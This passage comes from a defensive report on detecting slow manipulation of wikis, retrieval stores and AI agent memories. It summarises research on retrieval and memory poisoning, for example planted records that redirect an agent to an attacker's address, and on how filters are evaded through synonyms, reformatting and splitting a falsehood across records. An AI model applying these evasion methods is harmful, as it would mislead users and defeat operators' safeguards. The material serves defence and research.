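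Carlini and colleagues proposed protecting snapshots by copying the articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot back and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. On English Wikipedia, extending the waiting time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits reverted in time from 50% to 90%. But that estimate comes only from edits that somebody eventually reverted. Nobody reverts the Dorvexin edits, so a delay of a day or even a month would let them all through. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that gradual changes that look valid to a reviewer would defeat this defence.

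### What maintainers have adopted since

Six of the datasets in the study, including LAION-400M, began publishing SHA-256 hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. The team also added an optional hash check to the most popular download program. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes. Publishing hashes helps only if people check them. Two older face datasets had included hashes for years, but nearly all the download scripts ignored them.

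In response to the study, LAION (2024), the nonprofit behind several of these datasets, computed hashes for its larger LAION-5B collection in March 2023. After a researcher reported in December 2023 that the collection contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse, LAION compared its hashes with lists from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open them. The hashes also allow users to reject images that have changed since early 2023. But the collection draws on web pages gathered up to September 2022, so if LAION computed the hashes from a fresh download, any image replaced between those dates would count as the original.

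Wikimedia has made other changes to its snapshots. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), the Foundation decided in January 2026 to introduce a new export process and to publish once a month instead of twice. Neither that entry nor the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page mentions a random order or a holding period. A bad edit that gets into a snapshot now stays in the newest copy for about a month, up from less than three weeks.

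Official advice has moved closer to the study. In May 2025, American security agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *AI Data Security* (2025). ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* (2025) lists the guidance's ten recommendations, which include checking data integrity in storage and transport and signing revisions of trusted data.

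### Derived text can get around a manifest

A manifest is a list of approved documents with their hashes. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested one on British building guidance, where answers such as the minimum width of an escape stair are easy to check. LightRAG, the system in the test, retrieves passages in the usual way. It also uses a language model to extract a graph of entities and relations from the documents, with a short description of each, and adds these descriptions to the prompt.

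The experiment planted five false documents for each of 72 questions. Without a defence, 42% of the answers were correct, and 15.7% gave the planted value and left out the correct one. A filter that favoured passages from documents on the manifest raised the share of correct answers to 86% and cut the share of planted answers to 2.3%. In one run with all the defences switched on, none of the 2,876 passages the model received came from the 360 planted documents.

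Yet with the filter alone, five of 216 answers still gave the planted value, without citing any planted passage. For two such questions from a later run, the author recorded the full prompt three times each. Each time, the false claim appeared in the graph's descriptions but not in the passages. LightRAG had written those descriptions from all the documents it indexed, approved or not, and had kept no record of which document each one came from, so the filter could not check their sources.

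A genuine document got through the same way. The author indexed a real amendment from 2026, left it off the manifest and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 17 correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was on the manifest and 3 when it was not in the store. The filter seemed not to harm honest updates, but only because it had failed to block this one.

He's thesis covers a single system and only a few recorded prompts, so it can't show how often false text takes this route. Its practical advice still seems sound. A manifest should control what the system indexes, not just what it retrieves, and derived descriptions need their own provenance. The same reasoning applies to an agent that condenses a long conversation into a note. Even a flawless manifest would not check the content itself, though. Every new version of the Dorvexin page that the page's owner approves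 would get a valid entry.

### Letting new content in on probation

Checking takes time, and some users want new documents to be searchable immediately. Xu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the model can retrieve unchecked content, but only for a limited period. When an item arrives, the system quickly screens it, labels it provisional and sets a deadline. Searches then rank it with all the others while a verifier examines it. To become trusted, it must pass separate checks of its source and its content. If it has not passed both by the deadline, the system hides it. If it passes them later, the system restores it as trusted, but it never gets a second provisional period.

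The timer has to run independently of the verifier, because an overloaded verifier would otherwise delay the hiding as well. In a simulation with a fifty-fold backlog, unchecked items stayed visible for fifty times the permitted period when the two shared a queue, and for about the permitted period when they did not. The guarantee is

$$E_u\le T_p+\delta_{\text{hide}},$$

where $E_u$ is the time for which an unchecked item is visible, $T_p$ is the permitted period and $\delta_{\text{hide}}$ is the delay before searches stop returning a hidden item. In one database set-up that delay was around 0.4 seconds, which is a lot when the permitted period is one second.

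The main experiment used 600 newsgroup posts and a few false texts written to match particular queries. The table shows how often searches returned a false text while the verifier had a backlog. The figures are medians over five versions of the test.

| Policy | What happens to a new item | False texts retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | Visible from the start | 49 |
| Check first | Invisible until it passes | 0 |
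| Check later, no deadline | Visible until the verifier rejects it | 34 |
| Provisional visibility | Visible for one second, then hidden unless it has passed | 7 |

When the verifier kept up, the deadline made no difference, and the last two policies each let three through. Checking first was the safest policy, but under the backlog honest content took 6.3 seconds to appear, compared with 3 milliseconds with provisional visibility. Provisional visibility had less of an advantage than those times suggest, because every honest item in the backlog test reached its deadline unchecked and disappeared again, typically for about five seconds.

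These results assume a verifier that is always right. Xu and colleagues also tested a real detector designed for one style of poisoned text. It caught 125 of 128 texts in that style but only 4 of 64 in a variant with natural-looking text added at the end, and it rejected 65 of 320 honest posts. Every false text it passed stayed visible until the end of the test, because the deadline limits exposure only before the check.

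Each Dorvexin edit is such an item. Edits to a drug-safety page can also wait a day for a reviewer, so the company has little reason to show them unchecked. Reviewing them first would stop cruder attacks but not this one.

### Removing content by its lineage

The protocol's records are more useful against a slow campaign than its deadline. Once something has raised suspicion, a defender can use an item's lineage, the chain from source and batch to passage and embedding, to hide everything connected with it. Xu and colleagues tested this at three scopes, and each removed all the false content. Collateral removal of honest content was about 83% when they hid everything from the same source, 43% for the same batch and zero for the exact items. They recommend the narrowest scope that the evidence supports. If someone has stolen a publisher's credentials, for example, the defender has to hide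 everything from that publisher.

Batches would help little with the Dorvexin page, since its forty edits arrived one at a time over a year. Hiding everything the accounts involved contributed would work better, but it would also remove any honest work they had done, and it requires knowing which accounts belong together.

Hidden content may also return, because its embeddings can remain in the index for a while and in backups for longer. Xu and colleagues therefore advise keeping a list of removals and applying it whenever someone restores a backup or rebuilds the index. Removal would miss text without a recorded lineage, such as the graph descriptions in He's thesis.

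## Scoring each change by itself, and what that misses

Once a system records every change, the defender can score each one for how suspicious it looks. Wikipedia has long relied on such scores because its editors change around 16 pages a second, too many for any group of volunteers to read.

### How Wikipedia scores edits

Several language editions of Wikipedia have bots that automatically revert, or undo, bad edits. The one on English Wikipedia, ClueBot NG, is maintained by volunteers and uses a neural network trained on edits that people had sorted into vandalism and legitimate changes.

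The Wikimedia Foundation built ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service, in the 2010s to score each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be damaging. A person then decides what to do about the edit. The score depends on lists of offensive and informal words and on facts about the page, the edit and the editor. Patrollers, the volunteers who check new edits, choose a threshold and read the edits that score above it. In an English Wikipedia example from Wikimedia Phabricator's *more better model information and threshold optimizations*, a threshold of 0.148 catches 91% of the damaging edits and lets patrollers skip 74% of all edits.

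ORES covered 28 languages and needed a separate model and word lists for each. In *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023) replaced these with a single model for 47 languages, which estimates the probability that someone will revert an edit. Software first compares the new version of a page with the previous one to find the sentences that the editor inserted, removed or changed. Three language models, one for each kind of change, score these sentences, and a fourth estimates from the page's title how often people revert edits to it. A final classifier combines the four results with the size of the edit, the page's language, information about the editor, and counts of the words, references and other elements that changed.

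The team trained the system on 8.6 million edits from the first half of 2022 and tested it on 1.1 million from the following week, about 7% of which had been reverted. The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reverted edit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unreverted edit. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | ORES | Multilingual model |
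|---|---|---|
| AUC, all editors | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| AUC, anonymous editors | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Share of flagged edits that someone reverted, at a threshold that catches 75% of reverts | 22% | 28% |
| How many times as often it flags anonymous editors as registered ones | 20.0 | 9.5 |

The last row measures fairness. People reverted anonymous editors' edits 7.9 times as often as registered editors' edits. ORES greatly exaggerated this difference, and the new model exaggerates it slightly. The exaggeration matters to Wikipedia because newcomers whose good edits get reverted tend to leave.

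Whether the editor is anonymous is still the new model's most influential feature. A rule that simply flags every anonymous edit reaches an AUC of 0.75. The Dorvexin editors are colleagues with accounts, so a model of this kind would give their edits a lower risk score from the start. The model also analyzes only the text. When someone swaps a large trial for a small one in a footnote, it detects that a reference changed but not which study the page now cites. It doesn't score new pages, where Zhemao added most of her invented history.

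A newer model, described in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025), does the same job for Wikidata, the database of facts that Wikipedia, search engines and voice assistants draw on. Wikidata stores much of its content as triples, such as Bulgaria, anthem and the anthem's title. In 2017 a vandal changed that title, and iPhones gave the pop song "Despacito" as Bulgaria's national anthem. The model turns each changed triple into a short text, so that one language model can score changes to both facts and descriptions. A second classifier then adds information about the edit and the editor. The system reached an AUC of 0.92 on edits from three later months. To find 99% of the vandalism, patrollers would have to read 29% of the edits with the new model and 55% with ORES. The new model was also fairer to anonymous and new editors than ORES, although a version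 that ignored the editor was fairer still.

### What runs in 2026

The Foundation's own automatic revert tool, Automoderator, reverts an edit when the edit's score exceeds a threshold that each wiki's administrators control. Until this year, it always used an older, language-independent model. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Evaluate the impact of temporary accounts on automoderator* describes that model as biased against editors without accounts. Ukrainian Wikipedia switched Automoderator off after reviewing the mistakes it made with this model.

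The multilingual model became available on 11 March 2026 on wikis that already used Automoderator. By spring only the Bangla edition had switched to it, and it was not working there, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *set AutoModeratorMultiLingualRevertRisk with available wikis*. Administrators can set its threshold anywhere from 0.85 to 1. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Announce multilingual revert risk model for Automoderator at wikis already using*, the Foundation advises starting high, for example at 0.99, and lowering the threshold slowly while checking for mistakes.

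Automoderator's error rate is uncertain. From data on Indonesian Wikipedia, Foundation staff estimated that about 10% of its reverts would be wrong at a threshold of 0.65 and about 1% at 0.87. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* records that they then tested the 0.87 threshold on a week of 4,508 edits to Simple English Wikipedia. Automoderator would have reverted about 580 of them, while people and bots together had reverted 509. So at least 70 of its reverts, or one in eight, would have undone edits that neither people nor bots had reverted. A staff member doubted that editors had missed that many bad edits and concluded that the threshold probably does not suit this wiki.

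The same comparison gives error rates for two volunteer-run bots, counting a revert as a mistake if someone other than the original editor undid it. The bot on Romanian Wikipedia, which uses the multilingual model with a threshold of 0.95, had an error rate of 1.7%. The older bot on Simple English Wikipedia had a rate of 6.2%, but it made only about 32 reverts in the week, so that figure is based on two mistakes. All these rates are shares of the bots' reverts, so they are not comparable with the usual false-positive rate, which is the share of honest edits that a filter flags.

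### What a model learns from reverts

The training data for these models has a flaw that matters little for vandalism and a great deal for slow manipulation. A model trained on reverts learns to predict what editors notice. A hostile edit that nobody noticed enters the data as an example of a good edit. If $x$ stands for everything the model can see about an edit, then a perfectly trained model gives it the score

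$$P(\text{revert}\mid x)=P(\text{hostile}\mid x)\,n(x)+P(\text{honest}\mid x)\,m(x),$$

where $n(x)$ is the probability that editors notice and revert a hostile edit of this kind, and $m(x)$ is the probability that they revert an honest one by mistake. Suppose half of all edits that soften a safety warning were hostile, and editors reverted 2% of the hostile ones and 2% of the honest ones. The correct score for every such edit would be 0.02. More data would not help, since the model would be right about the question it was trained on.

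On a captured wiki, the labels can even be reversed. The administrators of Croatian Wikipedia deleted edits that contradicted their position and kept their own, so a model trained on edits from those years would have learned to flag the corrections.

Cleaning the data can remove further evidence. Both teams left out "edit wars", in which editors revert each other, because software cannot easily tell which side is repairing the page. For Wikidata, dropping edit wars and self-reverted edits removed 57.7% of the edits first labelled as reverted. These exclusions make sense for a vandalism filter, but a manipulator who meets resistance may well end up in an edit war.

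Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge that their Wikidata labels miss bad edits that nobody has reverted yet. As a check, they asked an experienced editor to judge 1,000 edits independently, and the new model again did better than ORES, with an AUC of 0.93. But that figure covers only the 755 edits the editor was sure about, and slow manipulation would probably be among the rest.

### Filters for document stores

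A company's document store or an agent's memory rarely has years of reverts to learn from, so their filters usually compare a new text with existing texts or with users' questions.

One such filter measures how far a document lies from the centre of the corpus. With $\mathbf e_x$ for the embedding of document $x$ and $\bar{\mathbf e}_C$ for the average embedding of the corpus, the score is

$$d(x)=1-\cos(\mathbf e_x,\bar{\mathbf e}_C),$$

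which grows as the document's meaning departs from what is typical. Another filter looks for rare words. It gives each word a weight that is higher the fewer documents contain it, and averages the weights over the text.

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tried such filters on about 68,000 questions and answers from a computer-security forum and on about 97,000 Wikipedia articles. The planted documents explained how to get around security controls. They were 13 to 62 times harder to detect on the forum than on Wikipedia, because words such as "bypass" and "injection" are common on a security forum but stand out in an encyclopedia. The planted documents were also easier to spot on Wikipedia because they turned up in answers to harmless questions. This happened in all nine trials there and in 25 later ones, but in only three of nine on the forum.

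Thornton calls the work on detection exploratory, and nine trials per corpus is very few. The explanation is still convincing, and it means that a filter's results on a public test set are a poor guide to how it will do on a company's own documents. The Dorvexin wiki resembles the forum, because every word in the sentence that recommends the drug "with routine monitoring" already appears on hundreds of the wiki's pages. A different measure, whether a document is retrieved mainly for sensitive questions, gave the most consistent signal across the two corpora. It would not single out the Dorvexin page, because staff who asked about kidneys were getting that page before anyone tampered with it. Thornton also describes tracking how often each document is retrieved over time, but did not test this because it would have required a long deployment.

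Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, looks for records that lie suspiciously close to the questions users ask, as a false record must if the system is to retrieve it. MEMSAD keeps a list $\mathcal H$ of recent questions and scores a new record $c$ by its similarity to the nearest one:

$$s(c)=\max_{q\in\mathcal H}\cos(E(c),E(q)),$$

where $E$ computes the embedding. It rejects the record if $s(c)>\hat\mu+\kappa\hat\sigma$. Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the average and the standard deviation of the scores of records known to be honest, and $\kappa$ sets how strict the filter is. The version Gowda recommends for use also takes into account the average similarity to all the questions, in order to catch records aimed at many of them.

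This design is attractive because it offers a mathematical guarantee. It flags records using the same score that gets them retrieved, so any small shift of the embedding that makes a false record less likely to be flagged also makes it less likely to be retrieved. Gowda proves that the design always detects a false record that is closer to the targeted question than every honest record by a sufficient margin, provided the list of questions is trustworthy. In tests on three published attacks, combinations of defences caught every planted record without a false alarm.

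Gowda points out that the guarantee has a gap, because people change texts word by word rather than by smoothly shifting an embedding. Replacing words with synonyms got records past the filter with almost no loss in retrieval. An extension that also compares letter sequences only partly closes the gap.

For slow manipulation, the margin is a bigger problem than the synonyms. Suppose the January version of the Dorvexin page has a similarity of 0.82 to questions about Dorvexin and kidneys. The December version will also score about 0.82, because it covers the same subject in nearly the same words. The margin over the honest text is close to zero, so the guarantee does not apply. A stricter threshold would reject the honest page too. Embeddings also register changes in numbers poorly, which would hide a change of dose.

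### Fluent text has no defect to measure

The filters so far look for text that is out of place. Another common approach looks for text that reads oddly, using perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a passage is according to a language model. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) explains why this fails against false passages written by a language model. On the planted texts from *PoisonedRAG*, a perplexity filter had an AUC of 0.25 on one set of questions and 0.12 on another. Both are far below 0.5, which means the false passages usually had lower perplexity than the genuine ones.

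Mohanty and colleagues saw a similar result with their own screen, which combined several surface signals. When they changed only the formatting of 500 false documents, all 500 got through.

A false sentence can be worded just like a true one. "Patients with kidney disease can take this drug with routine monitoring" is true of many drugs but false of Dorvexin, and a filter that checks only the sentence can't detect the error. Perplexity is still useful for catching the garbled text that some attacks on retrieval produce, but a colleague editing a wiki page has no reason to write garbled text.

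### A day with 100,000 changes

The base rate can be far lower than the 0.4% of the company's wiki. Consider a large corpus with 100,000 changes a day, of which 20 are hostile, and a filter that catches 60% of hostile changes and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It flags 12 hostile changes and about 1,000 honest ones. The probability that a flagged change is hostile is

$$\frac{0.6\times 20}{0.6\times 20+0.01\times 99{,}980}\approx 0.012,$$

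or about one in 84. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would need 84 hours a day, the work of ten or eleven full-time staff, and eight hostile changes would still get through unflagged. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.012%, or one honest change in 8,300, without any loss in detection.

The published Wikipedia results come from a far easier test, because 7% of the edits in it had been reverted. In this example, only 0.02% of changes are hostile, a share 350 times smaller. The multilingual model's figures in the table above imply that when it catches 75% of the reverted edits, it also flags roughly 15% of the others. At that setting, it would flag nearly 15,000 honest changes a day in this example. The AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how rare hostile changes are.

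### Records that do harm only together

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of checking each change by itself. It assembled 1,227 cases in which an outsider gets false content into an AI agent's memory through a user's message, a tool's output or a message from another agent. People reviewed every case. The cases fall into three levels and target facts, preferences, instructions or the recorded state of a task.

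At level 1, with 353 cases, a single record contains the explicit falsehood, for example that a company's software service has moved to a new address, which belongs to the attacker. At level 2, with 253 cases, the same falsehood is split across several records. The claims that there are two environments, that the new one is faster, and that it has a particular address each appear in a separate record. At level 3, with 621 cases, a record has no effect until a particular occasion arises. For example, it may contain an instruction to copy an outsider in on the month-end financial report.

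The team ran every case on ten language models with three memory designs. The agent retrieved three records for each task. With a clean memory, it did the right thing 94% of the time. The table shows how often the agent with false records in its memory did what the attacker wanted, as a share of tasks averaged over the ten models.

| Defence | How it works | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
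| None | Stores everything | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Source weighting | Ranks records from less trusted sources lower when retrieving | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Consistency check | Rejects records that conflict with trusted ones | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Novelty filter | Rejects records with many unfamiliar words or addresses | 41% | 20% | 54% |
| The three above combined | Two filters at writing, weighting at retrieval | 4% | 12% | 14% |
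| Language-model judge | Asks a model whether the record is safe to store | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects surprising text | 50% | 45% | 69% |
| Perplexity and novelty | Combines surprise with unfamiliar content | 21% | 28% | 37% |
| Five other filters | Adapted from defences against malicious prompts and memory entries | 8–15% | 30–32% | 35–40% |

The consistency check removed about nine-tenths of the harm at level 1 but little more than half at level 2. It compares a new record with each trusted one and computes a risk of

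$$r=0.45\,a+0.35\,s+0.20\,u.$$

Here $a$ is the overlap in wording, $s$ marks conflicts in details such as web or email addresses, and $u$ marks words such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects a record if its risk $r$ exceeds 0.58. A direct overwrite tends to raise all three terms. An edit that changes "must not" to "should not" contains no conflicting address and no such word, so its risk cannot exceed 0.45, however closely it matches the old sentence.

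Better weights would not remove the underlying difficulty. A check made when a record is written can use only that record, its source and what the memory already holds. It has no access to later records or the question that will bring them together. Each piece at level 2 is harmless when it is checked, and many honest records look just like it, so the defence must either admit the pieces or reject a lot of useful information.

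The defences did not do worst at level 2, but this may be due more to the test than to the defences. The attack works only if the agent retrieves all the pieces together, and there were just three places in the retrieval results. With filters at writing time, the system stored the pieces but did not retrieve them all in 39% of the level 2 cases. When it did retrieve them all, they caused the harmful action 84% of the time. Source weighting also did well because moving one piece down the ranking is enough to stop the agent from retrieving the full set. On a wiki page the pieces are next to each other, so a system that retrieves the page may well get several at once. The Dorvexin editors would also count as a trusted source.

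These defences harm honest users more than they appear to. Gao and colleagues set the adjustable filters to reject about 15% of honest records in a separate sample. Accuracy with a clean memory hardly fell in most cases, but the consistency and novelty filters let the original honest records in without checking them. In an additional test, the agents needed a legitimate update to do their task, and a defence that rejected every update left them with an accuracy of 2%. Even in the main test, the plain perplexity filter reduced accuracy with a clean memory to 61%.

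The pieces in these cases arrive over a few interactions rather than months. *MemPoison* therefore tests harm caused by combining pieces, which also occurs in slow manipulation, but not the effect of a long delay between them.

### Removing records in pairs

To find out which records were responsible for a bad answer, Gao and colleagues removed them and asked again. Let $r$ be the agent's response with all retrieved records, $r_{-i}$ the response without record $i$, and $d$ a measure of how much two responses differ. The influence of a single record is $\Delta_i=d(r,r_{-i})$. For two records, the measure is

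$$\Omega_{ij}=\Delta_i+\Delta_j-d(r,r_{-ij}),$$

where $r_{-ij}$ is the response without either of them.

Suppose $d$ is 1 when removing records changes the answer from false to true and 0 when the answer stays the same. If the false answer depends on both records, removing either or both corrects it, so $\Omega=1+1-1=1$. A positive $\Omega$ is a sign that the records do harm only in combination. In the level 2 cases, $\Omega$ averaged 0.18, and removing all the planted pieces corrected 89% of the harmful responses.

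The measure can also be negative. If either of two records is enough to support the false answer, removing one changes nothing but removing both corrects the answer, so $\Omega=0+0-1=-1$. Zhemao's articles worked this way because each invented detail had support elsewhere. An investigator should therefore look for large values of either sign. If three or more records are each enough to support the false answer, even removing them in pairs would not change it.

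Unlike the researchers, a defender does not know which records were planted and so has to check every pair. Ten retrieved passages make 45 pairs, which is manageable for one suspicious answer, but the forty Dorvexin edits make 780. The method also requires a bad answer to start from, so it can help explain an alarm but cannot screen changes as they arrive.

### What the scores are still good for

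Scoring each change by itself takes little effort and catches careless manipulators, such as those who insert an obvious falsehood, paste in garbled text or openly overwrite an address. The level 1 results suggest that simple checks stop most of these changes, which leaves reviewers more time for cases that need judgement.

For all other changes, the score is more useful as a record than as a basis for immediate action. Automoderator acts only on scores of 0.85 or more when it uses the multilingual model, so it does nothing about an edit that scores 0.3. The defender should still store that score and the version of the model that produced it, because later steps can pool many weak scores from one page or one group of accounts. Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *Editorial governance under pressure*, which studied the pages of American politicians during the 2024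 election. They combined revert-risk predictions with a statistical search for points at which editing changed, and read more than 1,700 edits by hand. Automoderator now has a log-only mode, in which it reverts nothing. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Fix duplicate log entries in Automoderator* (2026) shows that this mode was being tested on Italian Wikipedia in May 2026. A company could run its own filter in the same way from the first day and store a score for every change, including the ones it would never stop.

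## Linking changes to the people or sources behind them

Pooling weak scores makes sense only for related edits, and the best reason to pool them is a common author. Suppose 5% of all edits to the company's wiki soften a statement, or about 500 of the year's 10,000 edits. Forty accounts with one such edit each would not stand out. But if one person ran all forty accounts and made only 45 edits with them, 40 of those 45 edits would soften a statement, when chance would predict two or three.

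The investigator has to link the accounts by something other than the softening itself. If the investigator picks forty edits out of 500 because they soften the text, their shared direction comes from that selection and is not evidence that the accounts are connected.

### How Wikipedia investigates sockpuppets

Some of the evidence that one person runs several accounts is public. *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (Solorio, Hasan and Mizan, 2013) lists the articles and topics the accounts edit, when they appear and make edits, and how they vote in disagreements. Writing style can help too. In one of the paper's cases, an editor and the suspected sockpuppet both left out the space after a full stop.

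Checkusers can also see confidential technical data. According to Meta-Wiki's *CheckUser* manual, this includes IP addresses, which identify network connections, the details a browser sends about itself and its device, and forwarding headers, which can reveal the address behind an intermediary server. Two accounts that share a home connection are probably related, but a shared address in a large office is weak evidence because many people use it. The Dorvexin editors all work for one company, so a shared office address would be no evidence against them. A wiki that deletes technical data after three months also cannot compare January's logins with December's.

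According to Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page, any editor can open an investigation but must point to specific edits that suggest a link between accounts. An administrator or a clerk, a volunteer who helps run the process, then compares the accounts' behaviour. Checkusers look at technical data only after someone has presented behavioural evidence, so they cannot search this data on a hunch. They almost never publicly connect a named account with an IP address. They report their findings using the scale in Wikipedia's guide to filing sockpuppet cases, which runs from "confirmed" through "likely" and "possible" to "unrelated". Administrators block confirmed sockpuppets indefinitely.

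Investigations are slow. On 11 December 2025, the list of open cases included one from mid-August that was still awaiting a final decision after a checkuser had finished. They also depend on honest investigators, which Croatian Wikipedia lacked. An investigation begins only when an editor becomes suspicious, so a manipulator whose edits all look reasonable may never face one.

### Ban evasion, recruited friends and open cooperation

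*Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (Raszewski and De Kock, 2025) distinguishes sockpuppetry, in which one person runs several accounts during the same period, from ban evasion, in which the person opens a new account only after losing the old one. In ban evasion, investigators can compare the new account with a known one, but the two accounts never vote together or support each other in a discussion. If a slow manipulator has never been caught, investigators have no known account to start from.

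Wikipedia's policy on multiple accounts also covers people who persuade friends or colleagues to join and take their side. Technical data and writing style are of little use for linking these accounts, because each person has their own device and way of writing. The only evidence may be that the accounts edit the same pages and support each other.

Open cooperation can produce the same evidence. If the company's safety team announces a review of every kidney warning, its members will edit the same pages in the same weeks and agree with each other. Unlike recruited friends, they have disclosed the arrangement. A company can spare its staff some false suspicion by keeping a list of such projects and checking it before investigating anyone.

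### What changed in 2025 and 2026

English Wikipedia used to show the IP address of anyone who edited without logging in. On 4 November 2025 it replaced these addresses with automatically generated names for temporary accounts, as Bri, Soni and HaeB (2025) reported in *Board shuffles, LLM blocks increase, IPs are going away*. Administrators and some other trusted users can still see the addresses. The Wikimedia Foundation requires those other users to have had an account for at least six months, made 300 edits and been active in the past year. The change protects editors who might face persecution at home, but volunteers without this access can no longer use IP addresses to help trace who made an edit.

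Wikimedia Phabricator's *Analyzing the roll-out of temp accounts on major pilots* compares the 30 days before and after 18 wikis introduced temporary accounts in mid-2025. The analysts found no significant change in the number of edits, the share of unregistered users' edits that others reverted, the total number of blocks or the number of checkuser searches. Blocks of IP addresses fell from 46.3% of all blocks to 20.4%, a much larger drop than in the same weeks of earlier years. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* reports similar results for English and Spanish Wikipedia, Wikimedia Commons and Wikidata. These comparisons are reassuring about everyday vandalism, but they cannot show whether volunteers now miss more sockpuppets, and 30 days is too short to judge the effect on a year-long campaign.

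Patrollers complained that checking these editors took longer. One person's edits could now appear under several temporary accounts, whereas a single IP address had once connected them, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Improve patrolling tools for connected temporary accounts*. The Foundation responded with a list of the temporary accounts that have shared an address with the one under review, then added an option to block them all at once. This saves time, but it could also block everyone who used the same school network. The developers therefore planned to measure whether administrators "meaningfully review accounts before blocking", according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Instrument bulk blocking of connected temporary accounts*.

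Privacy rules limit the use of these addresses. *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* (Sifaoui, 2025) describes a December 2025 update that lets people use the addresses only to deal with vandalism, harassment, spam and other violations. A company that logs its employees' devices needs similar limits, or managers will be tempted to use the records for other purposes.

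A second new tool, "suggested investigations", could matter more for slow manipulation because it works without anyone having to complain. The Foundation built it between August and October 2025. It combines signals from the site and shows suspicious accounts to checkusers, who decide whether to follow up, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Display suggested investigations to CheckUsers* (2025). The developers keep some details private, presumably so that abusers cannot work around them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how often the tool flags innocent people. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026) reports that the Foundation may offer a version to administrators and also plans automated detection of long-term abuse. It aims to speed up the response to long-term abuse by 20% and to sprees of vandalism by 10%. Both targets concern speed, so the Foundation could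 meet them without finding any campaign it would otherwise have missed.

### How well software links accounts

Solorio and colleagues collected 623 pairs of Wikipedia editors. Investigators had confirmed sockpuppetry in 305 pairs and rejected it in 105, and the other 213 pairs were editors who had never faced an investigation. A classifier compared the style of the editors' comments on discussion pages, which averaged 529 characters. It reached an F-measure of 73%, a score that combines precision (the share of accusations that are right) with recall (the share of sockpuppets it finds). The result is modest, since accusing every pair would find all the sockpuppets with 49% precision, for an F-measure of 66% for sockpuppet pairs. The team also dropped about 80 cases because the editors had never written on a discussion page, which would exclude manipulators who edit without joining discussions.

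Behaviour can be more revealing than style. *An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) studied nearly 63 million comments on nine sites, including CNN and Fox News. The sockpuppets were not labelled, so the team wrote a rule based on Wikipedia's practice. It linked two accounts if, in at least three discussions, both had posted from the same IP address within 15 minutes. To avoid linking strangers, the team first removed the busiest 5% of addresses and the 5% of accounts with the most addresses. The rule found 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups.

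Pairs of sockpuppets voted on each other's posts 9.4 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for random pairs of ordinary users. In discussions, one account openly backed the other in only about 30% of the pairs. Another 60% stayed neutral, and 10% argued against each other, sometimes with a weak objection that made the opposing side look foolish. A search only for accounts that praise each other would therefore miss most of these pairs.

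Kumar and colleagues then trained classifiers on the accounts' activity, their writing and the reactions of other users. It was difficult to tell a single sockpuppet from an ordinary user with similar activity (AUC 0.68), but given one known sockpuppet, a classifier could pick out its partner from two candidates (AUC 0.91). So a defender who has identified one hostile account has a much better chance of finding the others.

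The higher figure probably overstates how well the classifier would detect slow manipulation. The team defined sockpuppets as accounts that post from the same network in the same discussions within 15 minutes of each other, and the classifier could use the number of discussions two accounts shared. The data therefore would not count someone as a sockpuppet if they used a different network for each account or kept the accounts in separate discussions. A manipulator working over a year has no need to use two accounts so close together.

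Raszewski and De Kock tried to improve the use of writing style. A model trained on all known sockpuppets together learns how sockpuppets write in general, but an investigator wants to know whether these particular accounts have the same author, and usually has little text. The researchers treated each investigation as a separate learning problem. They began with a shared model whose parameters are $\theta$, adapted a copy to one investigation to get $\theta'$, and moved the shared model a small step towards it:

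$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\epsilon(\theta'-\theta),$$

where $\epsilon$, here 0.2, sets the size of the step. Repeating this over thousands of investigations produces a starting point from which the model can adapt to a new author after seeing a few examples. This technique is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

The full dataset has 23,610 investigations. The researchers used 12,194 to prepare the model and 1,355 others to test it. In each test case, the model received edit summaries from the most active sockpuppet and from ordinary editors who had worked on the same pages in the same period. It then had to identify the summaries written by the remaining sockpuppets. Earlier studies had trained their models on a mix of the sockpuppet accounts, which gave the models information that a real investigator would not have.

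| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Model trained first on all investigations merged together | 0.63 |
| Model trained only on the new investigation | 0.68 |
| Meta-learning | 0.79 |

Meta-learning did equally well with only 10 to 19 examples of the sockpuppets' writing. It depends on edit summaries, though, and about a quarter of all edits had none. The researchers suggest also using the text of the edits.

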